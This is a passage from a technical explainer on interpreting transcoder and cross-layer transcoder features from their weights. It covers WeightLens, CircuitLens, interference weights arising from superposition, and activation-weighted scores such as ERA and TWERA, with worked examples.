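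The researchers then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", where YY is a two-digit number, and ranked the layer-10 features by how much their activation varied. On these prompts, the top features received their largest contributions through the head from first-layer features for two-digit numbers. The first-layer features with the largest fixed weights through the head, which don't depend on the prompts, also had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the researchers did need activations to choose the head and the layer-10 features.

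To see which years drive a given layer-10 feature $t$, they took the ten first-layer features with the largest fixed weights into it through the head, and added up their de-embedding scores for each number $y$, weighted by those connections:

$$S_t(y) = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{top ten}} \big(d_s \cdot W_{OV}^{T} e_t\big)\,\big(w_y \cdot e_s\big).$$

They plotted these scores next to each feature's logit weights for the same 100 numbers. For the three features whose activation varied most, the scores were highest for numbers where the feature raised the logits of later years and lowered those of earlier ones. This suggests that each feature responds to a range of years and promotes the years after it. The pattern is easy to see because number tokens have a natural order. That order also makes it easier to see patterns in the features for two-digit addition in the 18-layer model of Ameisen and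 colleagues.

The researchers also compared the transcoder with the layer's own neurons. They ranked the features and the neurons by how much their activations varied over the 100 prompts, and set all but the top $k$ of each to zero. They converted the logits of the two-digit tokens into probabilities, and measured performance as the total probability of years after the starting year minus the total for years up to and including it. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder did better than the neurons. It recovered most of the original model's performance with a few features, although even the full transcoder fell short of the original.

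Performance fell sharply when the 24th feature, number 5315, was included. Its logit weights were flatter than those of the top three features, and it raised the logits of all the two-digit tokens by about the same amount. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the drop, but it cannot be the full explanation, because raising all the logits equally does not change the resulting probabilities. The drop must come from the remaining unevenness in the weights, or from indirect effects such as those through the last layer's MLP or the final normalisation. Direct logit attribution measures only direct effects, so it cannot identify which is responsible.

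### Automating the reading with WeightLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues automated this procedure and applied it to whole models in *Circuit Insights* (2025; ICLR 2026). Their WeightLens method describes features from weights, and their CircuitLens method uses activations to describe features that depend on context.

WeightLens goes through the model from the first layer to the last, and does the following for each feature:

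1. It computes the de-embedding and the logit weights, and keeps tokens whose values are unusually far above the average. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations for GPT-2 small, and 4.5 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.
2. It computes the fixed weights from every earlier transcoder feature, keeps those more than 3 standard deviations out, and adds the tokens that already describe those features to the list of candidates.
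3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards tokens that do not activate the feature. It then merges different forms of the same word.

The method assumes that a fixed weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others, and that a token that characterises a feature will activate it in any context, or with no context. The cutoffs would be too lenient without the check in the third step. If the weights from one earlier layer of 16,000 features were normally distributed, about 22 of them would be more than 3 standard deviations above the average by chance. A feature inherits descriptions from earlier features, so the errors would accumulate from layer to layer.

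Because of this check, WeightLens does not rely on weights alone, but it needs neither a dataset nor a second language model to write descriptions. The output tokens are not checked this way. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say these tokens can be noisy and treat them as optional.

WeightLens found at least one validated token for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 and 25.4% in Llama 3.2. These percentages are upper limits on the share of features it explains fully.

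The researchers compared the quality of the descriptions for Gemma with that of descriptions from two methods that show strongly activating text to a language model. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website about features. The other, MaxAct*, was based on 15 examples sampled from each feature's 1,000 strongest activations. An automated evaluation, which also relies on a language model, gave each description four scores. Clarity is high if text written from the description activates the feature. Responsiveness is high if the feature is more active on matching natural text than on random text. Purity is high if the feature is active mainly on matching text. Faithfulness is high if changing the feature changes how often the concept appears in the model's output. The table averages the published scores over ten layers.

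| Score | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

WeightLens scores clearly higher on clarity, partly because its descriptions consist of tokens that the researchers had already seen activate the feature. The clarity score tests whether text based on the description activates the feature. Its lower purity means that the features also respond to things the descriptions omit. The comparison is also skewed towards easier features, because WeightLens can describe only those that respond to particular tokens. The activation-based methods also did badly on the features without a WeightLens description.

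All three methods score close to zero on faithfulness. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since many transcoder features have similar effects and changing one rarely changes the output much. Whatever the reason, the scores provide little evidence that any of these descriptions captures what a feature does to the model's output.

### Where token lists stop working

A de-embedding can fail even for a feature with a simple meaning. A layer-20 feature in Gemma activates on variants of "all", but the top tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Part of the explanation is a layer-18 feature that has "All", "all" and "ALL" among its top tokens and a very large fixed weight to the layer-20 feature. On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer-18 feature contributes 8.0 to the layer-20 feature.

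The embedding of "all" contributes slightly more, 8.9, on the same prompt. This is consistent with the de-embedding, which ranks every token in the vocabulary by its direct weight, because "all" can have a substantial effect without being near the top. The 8.9 may also include contributions that pass through attention. The strange tokens at the top of the list are harder to explain. Similar oddities occur between pairs of features, and even some large direct weights from input tokens to output logits do nothing useful.

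A more basic difficulty is that a de-embedding covers only the token at the feature's own position and leaves out the context that attention heads bring from earlier positions. A list of separate weights also cannot show that a feature needs several inputs at once. Semicolons, years and surnames may each raise the input of the citation feature, but the list does not show whether a semicolon alone is enough to activate it.

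The check in WeightLens removes such features by design, but in one case it removes a connection that makes sense. A layer-3 feature in Gemma responds to Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib, and it has a large fixed weight from a feature for "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer-3 feature in isolation, so WeightLens drops both. It keeps "receptor", which activates the feature and often appears in its strongest examples, and the resulting description doesn't mention the code.

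The share of features with a validated description is high in the early layers of Gemma and Llama, falls in the middle, and partly recovers later. Layer 12 is Gemma's least readable layer, although only about 6 of its features are active on a typical token. Most of its features respond to very specific patterns in context. Some later features are readable because they link a token to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". GPT-2 small does not have the same dip. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the dip comes from the rotary position encoding in Gemma and Llama, which builds token positions into the attention calculation and adds nonlinearity, but do not test this.

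In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found a related pattern in SAEs, which suggests that the dip is not unique to transcoders. They computed both lists for every SAE feature in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a feature as token-related if the top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominated the list.

In Llama, the share of features with coherent input tokens was very high in the earliest layers and negligible after the first third of the model. The share with coherent output tokens started near zero and rose to over 50% in the last layer. Features in the middle layers thus tend to be far from both the input and the output, and neither list describes them well. In the Gemma models, both shares were high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. Gemma uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding,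 and its SAE features have similar encoder and decoder vectors, so the two lists largely coincide. A transcoder's encoder and decoder vectors serve different functions, so its two lists need not coincide.

The percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of a chosen layer, but the pattern across depth changed little when they varied the cutoffs for the output lists. They also checked the output lists by removing features. Removing features with coherent output tokens changed the logit of the top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size. They tested each feature on the prompt where it was most active, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

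### Adding context back with CircuitLens

CircuitLens accounts for context by calculating contributions on specific inputs instead of relying on input-invariant weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues run the model on a dataset and sample 100 activations of a feature across its full range of strengths. For each activation, they calculate how much every earlier token contributes through every attention head, then hide all the text except the activating token and the tokens with unusually large contributions. They can also let the model continue the text for up to 15 tokens and mark those that the feature helped to produce. They then group examples with similar contributing features and heads, and a language model describes each group and then merges the descriptions.

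The remaining tokens can reveal a pattern that the activations alone do not. One layer-12 feature in Gemma activates on many different nouns. The tokens that contribute through attention show that each noun refers to something already mentioned or comes with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". A layer-21 feature activates on "on" and certain verbs, but it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

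The number of groups per feature also indicates how much context matters. It averaged 1.05 in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7, so many middle-layer features have several distinct sets of causes, which a single list of tokens would mix together.

With a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, CircuitLens averaged a clarity score of 0.62 over the ten tested layers, compared with 0.43 for MaxAct* on the same data. With 24 million tokens, CircuitLens scored 0.43, and adding the WeightLens tokens raised this to 0.51. The fixed weights were therefore most useful as a supplement when there was little data.

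## Why unrelated features have large weights between them

Large weights between unrelated features are expected, including those that put "Penh" and "Gaulle" at the top of the de-embedding for a feature that responds to "all". Because of superposition, nearly all feature directions overlap a little, and among millions of pairs some overlap a lot by chance. The useless or harmful weights that result are called interference weights.

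### How large chance weights are

Suppose every encoder and decoder vector has length 1. If we choose the axes so that one encoder vector points along the first axis, its inner product with a random decoder vector is the decoder vector's first coordinate. This inner product is the weight between the two features. The squares of the decoder vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The weight averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$.

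The residual stream of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model has $d = 2{,}304$ dimensions, so the typical chance weight is $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/48$, or about 0.02. Even without any learned connections, the largest of $N$ chance weights is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln N / d}$, or about 0.1 for a million upstream features.

Whether 0.1 is large depends on the size of the real connections. Suppose a target reads equally from $k$ sources with orthogonal decoders. Its encoder is the sum of those decoders, scaled to length 1, so the weight from each source is $1/\sqrt{k}$. The table compares this with what would be expected by chance among a million unrelated features.

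| Real sources | Weight from each | Unrelated features with a weight at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 1 |
| 200 | 0.07 | about 340 |
| 400 | 0.05 | about 8,200 |

Sorting upstream features by weight works well when the target has a few strong inputs, but if it has hundreds of weak ones, most of the features at the top of the list would be there by chance. Going from one million upstream features to thirty million raises the largest chance weight by just over 10%, but it multiplies the number of chance weights above any given cutoff by thirty.

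Trained directions are not random, so one might hope that training finds a better arrangement. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of directions with all overlaps below a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the dimension, but the overlaps do not disappear. For $n$ directions of length 1, Shi and colleagues give the bound

$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

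The bound follows from the table of all inner products between the directions. Its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are non-zero, so the sum of their squares is at least $n^2/d$. That sum equals the sum of the squared entries in the table, and subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries, which are all 1, gives the bound. With a million directions in 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0208, the same as for random directions to three significant figures. Training can change which pairs overlap, but it cannot bring the total squared overlap below the bound.

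This bound concerns overlaps within one set of directions, but a similar constraint applies to virtual weights, which connect a decoder to an encoder. If the encoders are spread evenly over the stream, the squared weights from any decoder of length 1 average exactly $1/d$. If the features occupy fewer dimensions, chance weights are larger. In 500 dimensions, for example, their typical size would be 0.045.

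### Why training leaves these weights in place

Two features that never activate together can still have a positive weight between them. When the source feature is inactive, it contributes nothing to the target. When it is active, it raises the target's input, but the target stays below its threshold and outputs zero. A small change in the weight therefore doesn't affect the loss, so minimizing the loss does not push the weight toward zero.

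Suppose the source has an activation of 10 and the weight is 0.1, so it contributes 1 to the target's input. If everything else contributes −3, the total is −2, and a target with a threshold of zero stays off. The target would turn on only if the weight more than tripled. Training therefore limits how large such a weight can grow but doesn't push it towards zero.

Training also can't adjust one virtual weight in isolation, because each weight is the product of two vectors. Rotating the source feature's decoder vector to remove one unwanted weight also changes the source's weights to all other later features, some of which may be useful. A slightly harmful weight can remain because removing it would do more damage elsewhere.

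Some pairs of features that never activate together overlap more than expected by chance. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two ways overlapping features can cause errors. In alternating interference, one feature is present and can be mistaken for the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present and can be mistaken for one of them at greater strength. Toy models tend to learn overlaps that cause alternating interference but not ones that would cause much simultaneous interference. Mutually exclusive features, such as those for different fixed word sequences, never interfere simultaneously, so training can give them strongly overlapping directions with little added error.

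Negative overlaps do the least harm, because a ReLU removes them. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. When one of them is active with value $t$, the readouts of the other two are $-t/2$, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as when none is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it weakens the signal from active features too.

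Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested the effect of mutual exclusion by training a small network on two sets of 100 features. Each input activated two random features from one set and none from the other. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative ones, so in this network at least, features that never occurred together had some of the largest weights between them.

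### Unused weights in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of one feature in the CLT for their 18-layer research model by the size of the raw virtual weight. The feature, "Say a game name", promotes the names of games. Many of the features at the top of the ranking were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The most interpretable were another "Say a game name" feature and one for Ultimate frisbee. Both stayed near the top when the researchers reranked the connections using activation statistics, while many unrelated features dropped out. The raw weights therefore contained useful information, but a large weight did not reliably indicate a meaningful connection. This was a single example, and the researchers judged by eye which connections made sense.

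They also examined a larger sample that did not depend on such judgements. They drew 1,000 features, equally divided among the layers, from attribution graphs for addition prompts. They calculated all virtual weights into and out of these features, and checked which pairs ever co-activated in about 150 million tokens of the CLT's training data. Most of the weights were small. In many of the size ranges near zero, fewer than 10% of the weights connected features that ever co-activated.

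Large negative weights also often connected features that never co-activated, but this is weak evidence of interference. If a source strongly suppresses a target, the two will not be active together, so the weight may reflect real suppression.

Large positive weights are stronger evidence. Even among the largest one in a million of all weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones connected features that never co-activated. Ameisen and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive, since their sample may have missed the tokens on which these weights are used. That is less likely for features that are often active. The largest CLT for this model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, so an average feature would be active about 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. A connection used even 1% of those times would probably show up. For a feature active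 only a few times in the sample, the absence of co-activation is much weaker evidence.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the original analysis used the 18-layer model, so it does not show how common unused weights are in Haiku.

Attribution graphs largely avoid interference weights, because two features that never co-activate never have an edge between them. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason Anthropic's researchers turned to these graphs.

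### A toy model with a known circuit

Nobody knows which weights between features ought to be in a language model, so Olah and colleagues studied networks whose correct circuit they had chosen. They started with the toy model of superposition, $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$, which has to reproduce its input. The virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^T W$. In the ideal circuit, each feature connects only to itself, so the weights between different features come from representing more features than the hidden layer has dimensions.

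The researchers put 100 features into 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs, and trained two networks from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still did not match between the two networks.

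*Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, found a similar pattern in the weights from features to output tokens. However, for a feature representing base64, a way of writing data as text, the real weights and apparent interference weights overlapped in size, so researchers could not remove the interference simply by ignoring small weights. The identity circuit did not reproduce this overlap well.

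Olah and colleagues therefore used a more complicated target, $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, and trained a network to approximate it through a narrow layer:

$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b), \qquad U = W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}.$$

The network had 128 features and only 16 dimensions. The matrix $A$ consisted of eight separate blocks of 16 features each, with a tenth of the weights in each block non-zero. The intended circuit therefore had about 205 connections, while $U$ had 16,384 entries. In this network, real and interference weights did overlap in size.

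### Two definitions of interference

One definition compares the learned weights with the ideal ones. An observed weight is the sum of the ideal weight and an interference term, so interference is the difference between them. The other definition classifies each weight by its effect on the loss $L$:

$$\Delta L(U_{ij}) = L(\text{with } U_{ij} \text{ set to zero}) - L(\text{with } U_{ij} \text{ unchanged}).$$

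A weight is real if removing it raises the loss. It is interference if removing it makes no difference or lowers the loss.

Suppose the ideal weight is 0.8 and the network learns 0.5. The weight contains −0.3 of interference under the first definition, but it is a real weight under the loss definition if removing it increases the loss. If the ideal weight is zero and the network learns 0.3, the entire weight is interference under the first definition. It would still be real under the loss definition if it happened to cancel an error from another weight.

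In the toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether the weight belonged to the intended circuit. This is useful because researchers can measure loss in a real language model, where they have no matrix $A$ to compare against. But measuring this effect for every weight would require a separate test for each pair of features, and the largest CLT for Haiku has hundreds of trillions of pairs. Finding the ideal weights would be no easier, because researchers would have to store and train a separate number for every pair.

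A shortcut might be to reconstruct the ideal weights from the observed ones, much as compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. This requires the observed weights to be a linear function of the ideal ones, which Olah and colleagues doubt. In their counterexample, two features share one dimension in opposite directions, and both need to be doubled. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the weights for the two tasks would give 4.

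The toy-model evidence is preliminary. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat it like early results shared at a lab meeting, and express low confidence throughout. They had to search for settings where real and interference weights overlapped in size, and found none where the overlap lasted after training fully converged.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the main patterns of the second toy model, but keeps $W_{\text{down}}$ fixed during training because this gave the expected behaviour most consistently across settings. This suggests that a fixed bottleneck is enough to cause interference, even when the network cannot learn where to place its features.

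They also object that removing one weight at a time ignores how weights act together. Suppose two sources are always equally active and have weights of 0.4 and −0.4 into the same target. Removing either weight changes the target's input, so both may look important, but removing both changes nothing. Arora and colleagues instead ranked the weights, kept the top ones, set the rest to zero, and measured the loss. With a ranking learned by their method, the network sometimes had a lower loss with the reduced set of weights than with all of them, so the removed weights together had been increasing the loss.

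### Other reasons for a puzzling weight

A weight can look like interference because one of the features has the wrong label. Suppose a feature labeled "French text" also responds to a certain kind of computer code. A large weight from a code feature will look like noise until someone checks the inputs on which both features are active. The weight may be useful to the model, in which case removing it would raise the loss. Trained features often have mixed meanings, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports several such features in its own transcoder. Mislabeling cannot explain every case, because that study also found a large harmful weight directly between an input token and an output token, neither of which needs a label.

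Other weights are real but belong to a mechanism the researcher did not expect. For example, no feature can detect a sum of 5 in one step from the two numbers being added, though a researcher might look for one. If each number contributes separately to the feature's input, the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. A feature that is active on both of the correct sums must then also be active on at least one of the wrong ones.

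Ameisen and colleagues found that the CLTs get around this with intermediate "lookup table" features. One such feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Its weights are part of how the model adds, though they might look arbitrary to someone expecting the column-by-column method taught in school. When the researchers suppressed such lookup features in Haiku, its answers to 36+59 spread over a range of about 5.

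*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between feature directions can also be useful. When features are correlated, the overlap can help a network reconstruct both, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. A large weight between two related features may therefore reflect this correlation rather than a separate step in the computation, even if removing the weight would raise the loss.

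## Correcting the weights with activation statistics

A positive weight has no effect if the two features it connects are never active on the same token. Researchers can therefore find many interference weights by running the model on a lot of text and recording which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use such records to measure how active the source feature is when the target is active, then multiply each virtual weight by the result. (Their other remedy is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain, such as addition.) The corrected weights leave out many spurious connections, but they also leave out some real ones, and they depend on the text as well as the model.

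### Two ways to average a contribution

On a single token, source $s$ contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the input of target $t$ along the residual stream. Expected residual attribution (ERA) counts this contribution only when the target is active, and averages over all tokens:

$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s V_{st}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}.$$

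The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The virtual weight can move outside the average because it is the same on every token. Ameisen and colleagues note that Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed this quantity. This quantity is similar to the average edge between two features over many attribution graphs, but it includes only sources at the target's own token and leaves out everything that attention heads carry.

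ERA gives equal weight to all tokens on which the target is active, however weakly. This is a problem because weak activations are often polysemantic. Suppose a feature is active at 10 on 50 tokens that match its label and at 0.5 on 1,000 tokens that do not. The matching tokens make up less than 5% of those that ERA counts, so the sources with the highest scores may have little to do with the label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which weights each token by the target's activation:

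$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The fraction is a weighted average of the source's activation. In the example, the matching tokens now have half the total weight, since $50 \times 10 = 1{,}000 \times 0.5$.

The two scores also have different scales. If the target had the same activation whenever it was active, TWERA would equal ERA divided by the fraction of tokens on which the target is active. This difference in scale does not affect how sources rank for a single target. When ranking the targets of a single source, however, ERA favours targets that are active often, unlike TWERA. Both scores depend on the units of the target's activation, so comparisons between targets require normalised features.

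Target weighting can also hide one of a feature's real functions. Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The weaker activation was the relevant one on that prompt, but TWERA would give more weight to each "synergy" token when scoring the feature's inputs.

### Collecting the statistics

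Neither average involves the virtual weight, so a researcher can collect the activation statistics in one pass over a corpus and multiply by the weights afterwards. At each token, the program lists the active features. For every pair of these features in which the source is in an earlier layer than the target, it adds $a_s$ to one running total and $a_t a_s$ to another. It also keeps a total of $a_t$ for each target and a count of the tokens. The published formulas do not divide each contribution by the token's normalisation divisor.

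*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this kind of single-pass calculation for its own scores, which it estimates from about 537 million tokens. Separate machines can process different parts of the corpus and add their totals at the end.

Because feature activations are sparse, each token requires relatively few updates. In the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, an average token activates 88 features, which give at most 3,828 pairs to update out of about $5 \times 10^{13}$. Any pair that never co-activates has a score of zero, so there is no need to store it or compute its virtual weight. The list of pairs that co-activate at least once can still be very long, so a researcher may prefer to collect statistics for a few chosen targets.

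Estimating weights for rare features takes a lot of text, especially with TWERA, because a few strong activations can dominate a weighted average. A standard estimate of the effective number of tokens is $(\sum a_t)^2 / \sum a_t^2$. For the feature with 50 strong and 1,000 weak activations, this is about 190, compared with 1,050 active tokens.

### Five sources over ten tokens

In an example corpus of ten tokens, a target has an activation of 4 on token 1, 1 on token 2 and 0 on the rest. Five sources have weights into it.

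| Source | Virtual weight | Activation | $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)a_s]$ | ERA | $\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]/\mathbb{E}[a_t]$ | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Active only on tokens 5–6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 on tokens 1–2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.05 | 10 on every token | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | Active only on tokens 3–4, where it keeps the target off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
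| E | 0.5 | 6 on token 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

For source E, only token 2 counts. ERA is $(6/10) \times 0.5 = 0.3$. For TWERA, the average of $a_t a_s$ is $(1 \times 6)/10 = 0.6$ and the average of $a_t$ is $(4 + 1)/10 = 0.5$, so the score is $(0.6/0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

A has the largest raw weight, and both scores correctly remove it. A raises the target's input on tokens 5 and 6, but the target stays off, so the weight has no effect on this corpus.

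D also gets zero, which is a mistake, because without D the target would be active on tokens 3 and 4. D suppresses the target so completely that the two are never active together, which is why it gets the same weight as A.

C rises because it is always active. Its raw weight is a tenth of B's, but its TWERA is half of B's. It adds 0.5 to the target's input on all ten tokens, including the eight on which the target is off. C therefore acts as a small constant bias and does not help explain when the target fires.

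B and E have the same raw weight, but the two scores rank them in opposite order. E contributes 3 on token 2, while B contributes 1 on each of tokens 1 and 2, so E has the higher ERA. TWERA counts token 1 four times as heavily as token 2, which puts B first. If the weak activation on token 2 is unrelated to the target's usual meaning, B better indicates what the target represents. But E explains why the target fired on token 2, because the target would have been off without E's contribution.

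### The re-ranked game feature

The main published example is the "Say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues reranked its connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. They concluded that interference had been hiding useful signals in the raw weights.

That conclusion is plausible, but the example is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Features about games tend to be active in text about games, so sorting by co-activation alone would also produce a sensible-looking list. A weight that arose by chance between two game features would survive the correction, and a person reading the list would probably accept it. The published comparison is between TWERA and raw weights. Finding out how much the virtual weights add would require comparing the TWERA list with one based only on the activation statistics, or with one made with shuffled weights.

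Ameisen and colleagues themselves raise a related concern, that many extremely small virtual weights have strong TWERA values, as with source C. A virtual weight of zero gives a TWERA of zero, but almost any other weight can give a strong value if the features are active together often and strongly. The researchers take this as a sign that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation and changes which connections look important far more than removing large interference weights would.

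This is expected when one multiplies two numbers with very different ranges. In the tiny language model, the median size of the weights from the token "IN" to the output tokens was about a third of the largest. If typical and large weights differ by only a factor of three, but one source is active on all of the target's tokens and another on 1% of them, the activation statistics will usually determine the order.

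### Tests against known circuits

Toy models allow a less subjective test because researchers can measure how much each weight matters. Olah and colleagues called a weight real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They then checked how well four easily computed scores identified the real weights: the raw weight, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution, and how often the two features co-activate. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much of the total loss effect a score recovered than when they counted real weights equally. The first measure accounts for the fact that missing a real weight is less serious if that weight barely affects the loss.

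Arora and colleagues repeated the test in their version of the toy model and added two methods that use gradients of the loss. Expected Gradients averages the gradient over random points between the intact network and one with the weights removed. Their own method learns a ranking by training. They report that both "vastly outperform" the four scores that take little compute, and both came close to the best possible result at finding the weights with the largest individual effects on the loss. However, both take more compute because they need gradients for every weight.

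The toy model is also an unfavourable test for ERA and TWERA. Its input features activate independently, so every source sometimes co-activates with every target, and there are no pairs like A and the target for the statistics to remove. The activation statistics are similar for most pairs, so the scores mostly follow the raw weights. ERA and TWERA may do better relative to raw weights in a language model, where many pairs never co-activate.

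There is little evidence from language models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* treats ERA and TWERA as proxies for a weight's effect on the model's output, assuming that large effects on internal features lead to large effects on the output. It reports that expected attribution gives results quite similar to Fisher effectiveness, a more direct estimate of that effect. But the version of expected attribution it compares treats weights into features differently than ERA does, because ERA misses inhibition.

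### Connections that keep a feature off

Source D is an extreme case of a general bias in which more effective inhibition tends to produce a score closer to zero. A token on which the source only partly suppresses the target makes the connection's score more negative, because both features are active, but a token on which it suppresses the target completely contributes nothing. TWERA strengthens this bias by giving the most weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active despite the source.

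In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known entities suppress the "can't answer" features. If the suppression is always complete, ERA and TWERA are both zero, and a graph built from either score would omit the connection. Both scores would also miss any suppression that attention heads carry from an entity's name to a later token. Ameisen and colleagues warn that moving from single prompts to global circuits does not solve the problem, because filtering by co-occurrence removes connections in which one feature consistently prevents another from activating.

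Keeping all large negative weights doesn't work well either, because training can also produce them between features that never occur together, as in the toy model with two sets of features. We also need to know whether the target would have been active without the source.

A counterfactual score measures this directly. Let $h_t$ be the target's total input on a token. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* removes the source's contribution, passes the result through the feature's nonlinearity, and takes the difference:

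$$\Delta a_t = a_t - \text{JumpReLU}\big(h_t - a_s V_{st}\big).$$

Suppose that in the ten-token example D has an activation of 2 on tokens 3 and 4, the target's input there is −1, and the threshold is zero. D contributes −3 on each of these tokens, so without it the target's input and activation would both be 2. The difference is $0 - 2 = -2$ on each token. Averaged over the ten tokens, D scores −0.4, the largest of the five scores in magnitude. A still gets zero, and B and C keep their ERA scores of 0.2 and 0.1. E falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because it contributes 3 on token 2, where the target's activation is only 1, and removing E can lower that activation by at most 1.

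The better score takes more computation because the nonlinearity prevents it from being split into an activation statistic and a fixed weight. At every token, the program must pair each active source with every later feature, active or not. This is feasible with 4,096 features, but the largest CLT for Haiku would require billions of pairs per token instead of about 27,500. Most inactive targets are probably too far below their thresholds for any single source to matter, so a program could skip them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a similar approach for single prompts, looking for inactive features that are only "one ablation away" from being active.

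Removing one source at a time still misses redundant suppression. If two sources each contribute −3 and the target's input is −4, removing either one leaves the input at −1 and the target off. Both get a score of zero, although removing them together would raise the input to 2. This pattern could well occur with known entities, if several features for the same famous person all suppress the same "can't answer" feature.

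Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" circuit another way, by comparing pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair named a known person, such as Michael Jordan, and the other an invented one, such as "Michael Batkin". They looked at features that were active on at least one of the two prompts. This shows which features would have been active in a slightly different situation, so it can reveal even complete suppression, but someone has to think of the contrast first.

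### Dependence on the corpus

ERA and TWERA don't vary by prompt, but they do depend on the corpus used to calculate them. Suppose the worked example had an eleventh token, on which A had an activation of 3 and the target an activation of 6, with C still at 10 and the other sources off. A's ERA would rise from 0 to 0.55 and its TWERA from 0 to 3.3. A's connection, which had looked like interference, would then rank first on both lists, even though the model, including A's weight of 2, had not changed.

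A score of zero therefore means only that the two features were never active together in the sample, and the connection may still matter on a rare kind of input. Real corpora are much larger than this example, so one token will seldom matter as much, except for rare features. The mix of text can matter for common features too. Ameisen and colleagues trained their CLT for Haiku on both pretraining and fine-tuning data, since the model is a chat assistant. Statistics from web pages alone would probably include few cases in which an assistant declines to answer, so they would be of little use for judging the connections involved in refusals.

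Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this dependence limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method. They also object that TWERA's values can differ greatly from the original weights. Their WeightLens method needs no corpus, but it leaves out most context-dependent features.

Dependence on the corpus is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which connections the model uses on ordinary text, because how often a connection is used depends on the text. It is a more serious problem for someone who wants to list everything that could activate a feature. The raw weights include connections that no available text has used, along with a great deal of interference, and the correction removes both. Ameisen and colleagues plotted the raw weight next to TWERA for each connection of the game feature, which lets a reader see whether a high score comes from the weight or from the activation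 statistics. But connections that were never used in the sample have a TWERA of zero, so they do not appear near the top of a list ranked by TWERA.

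## Scoring each weight by its effect on the model's output and loss

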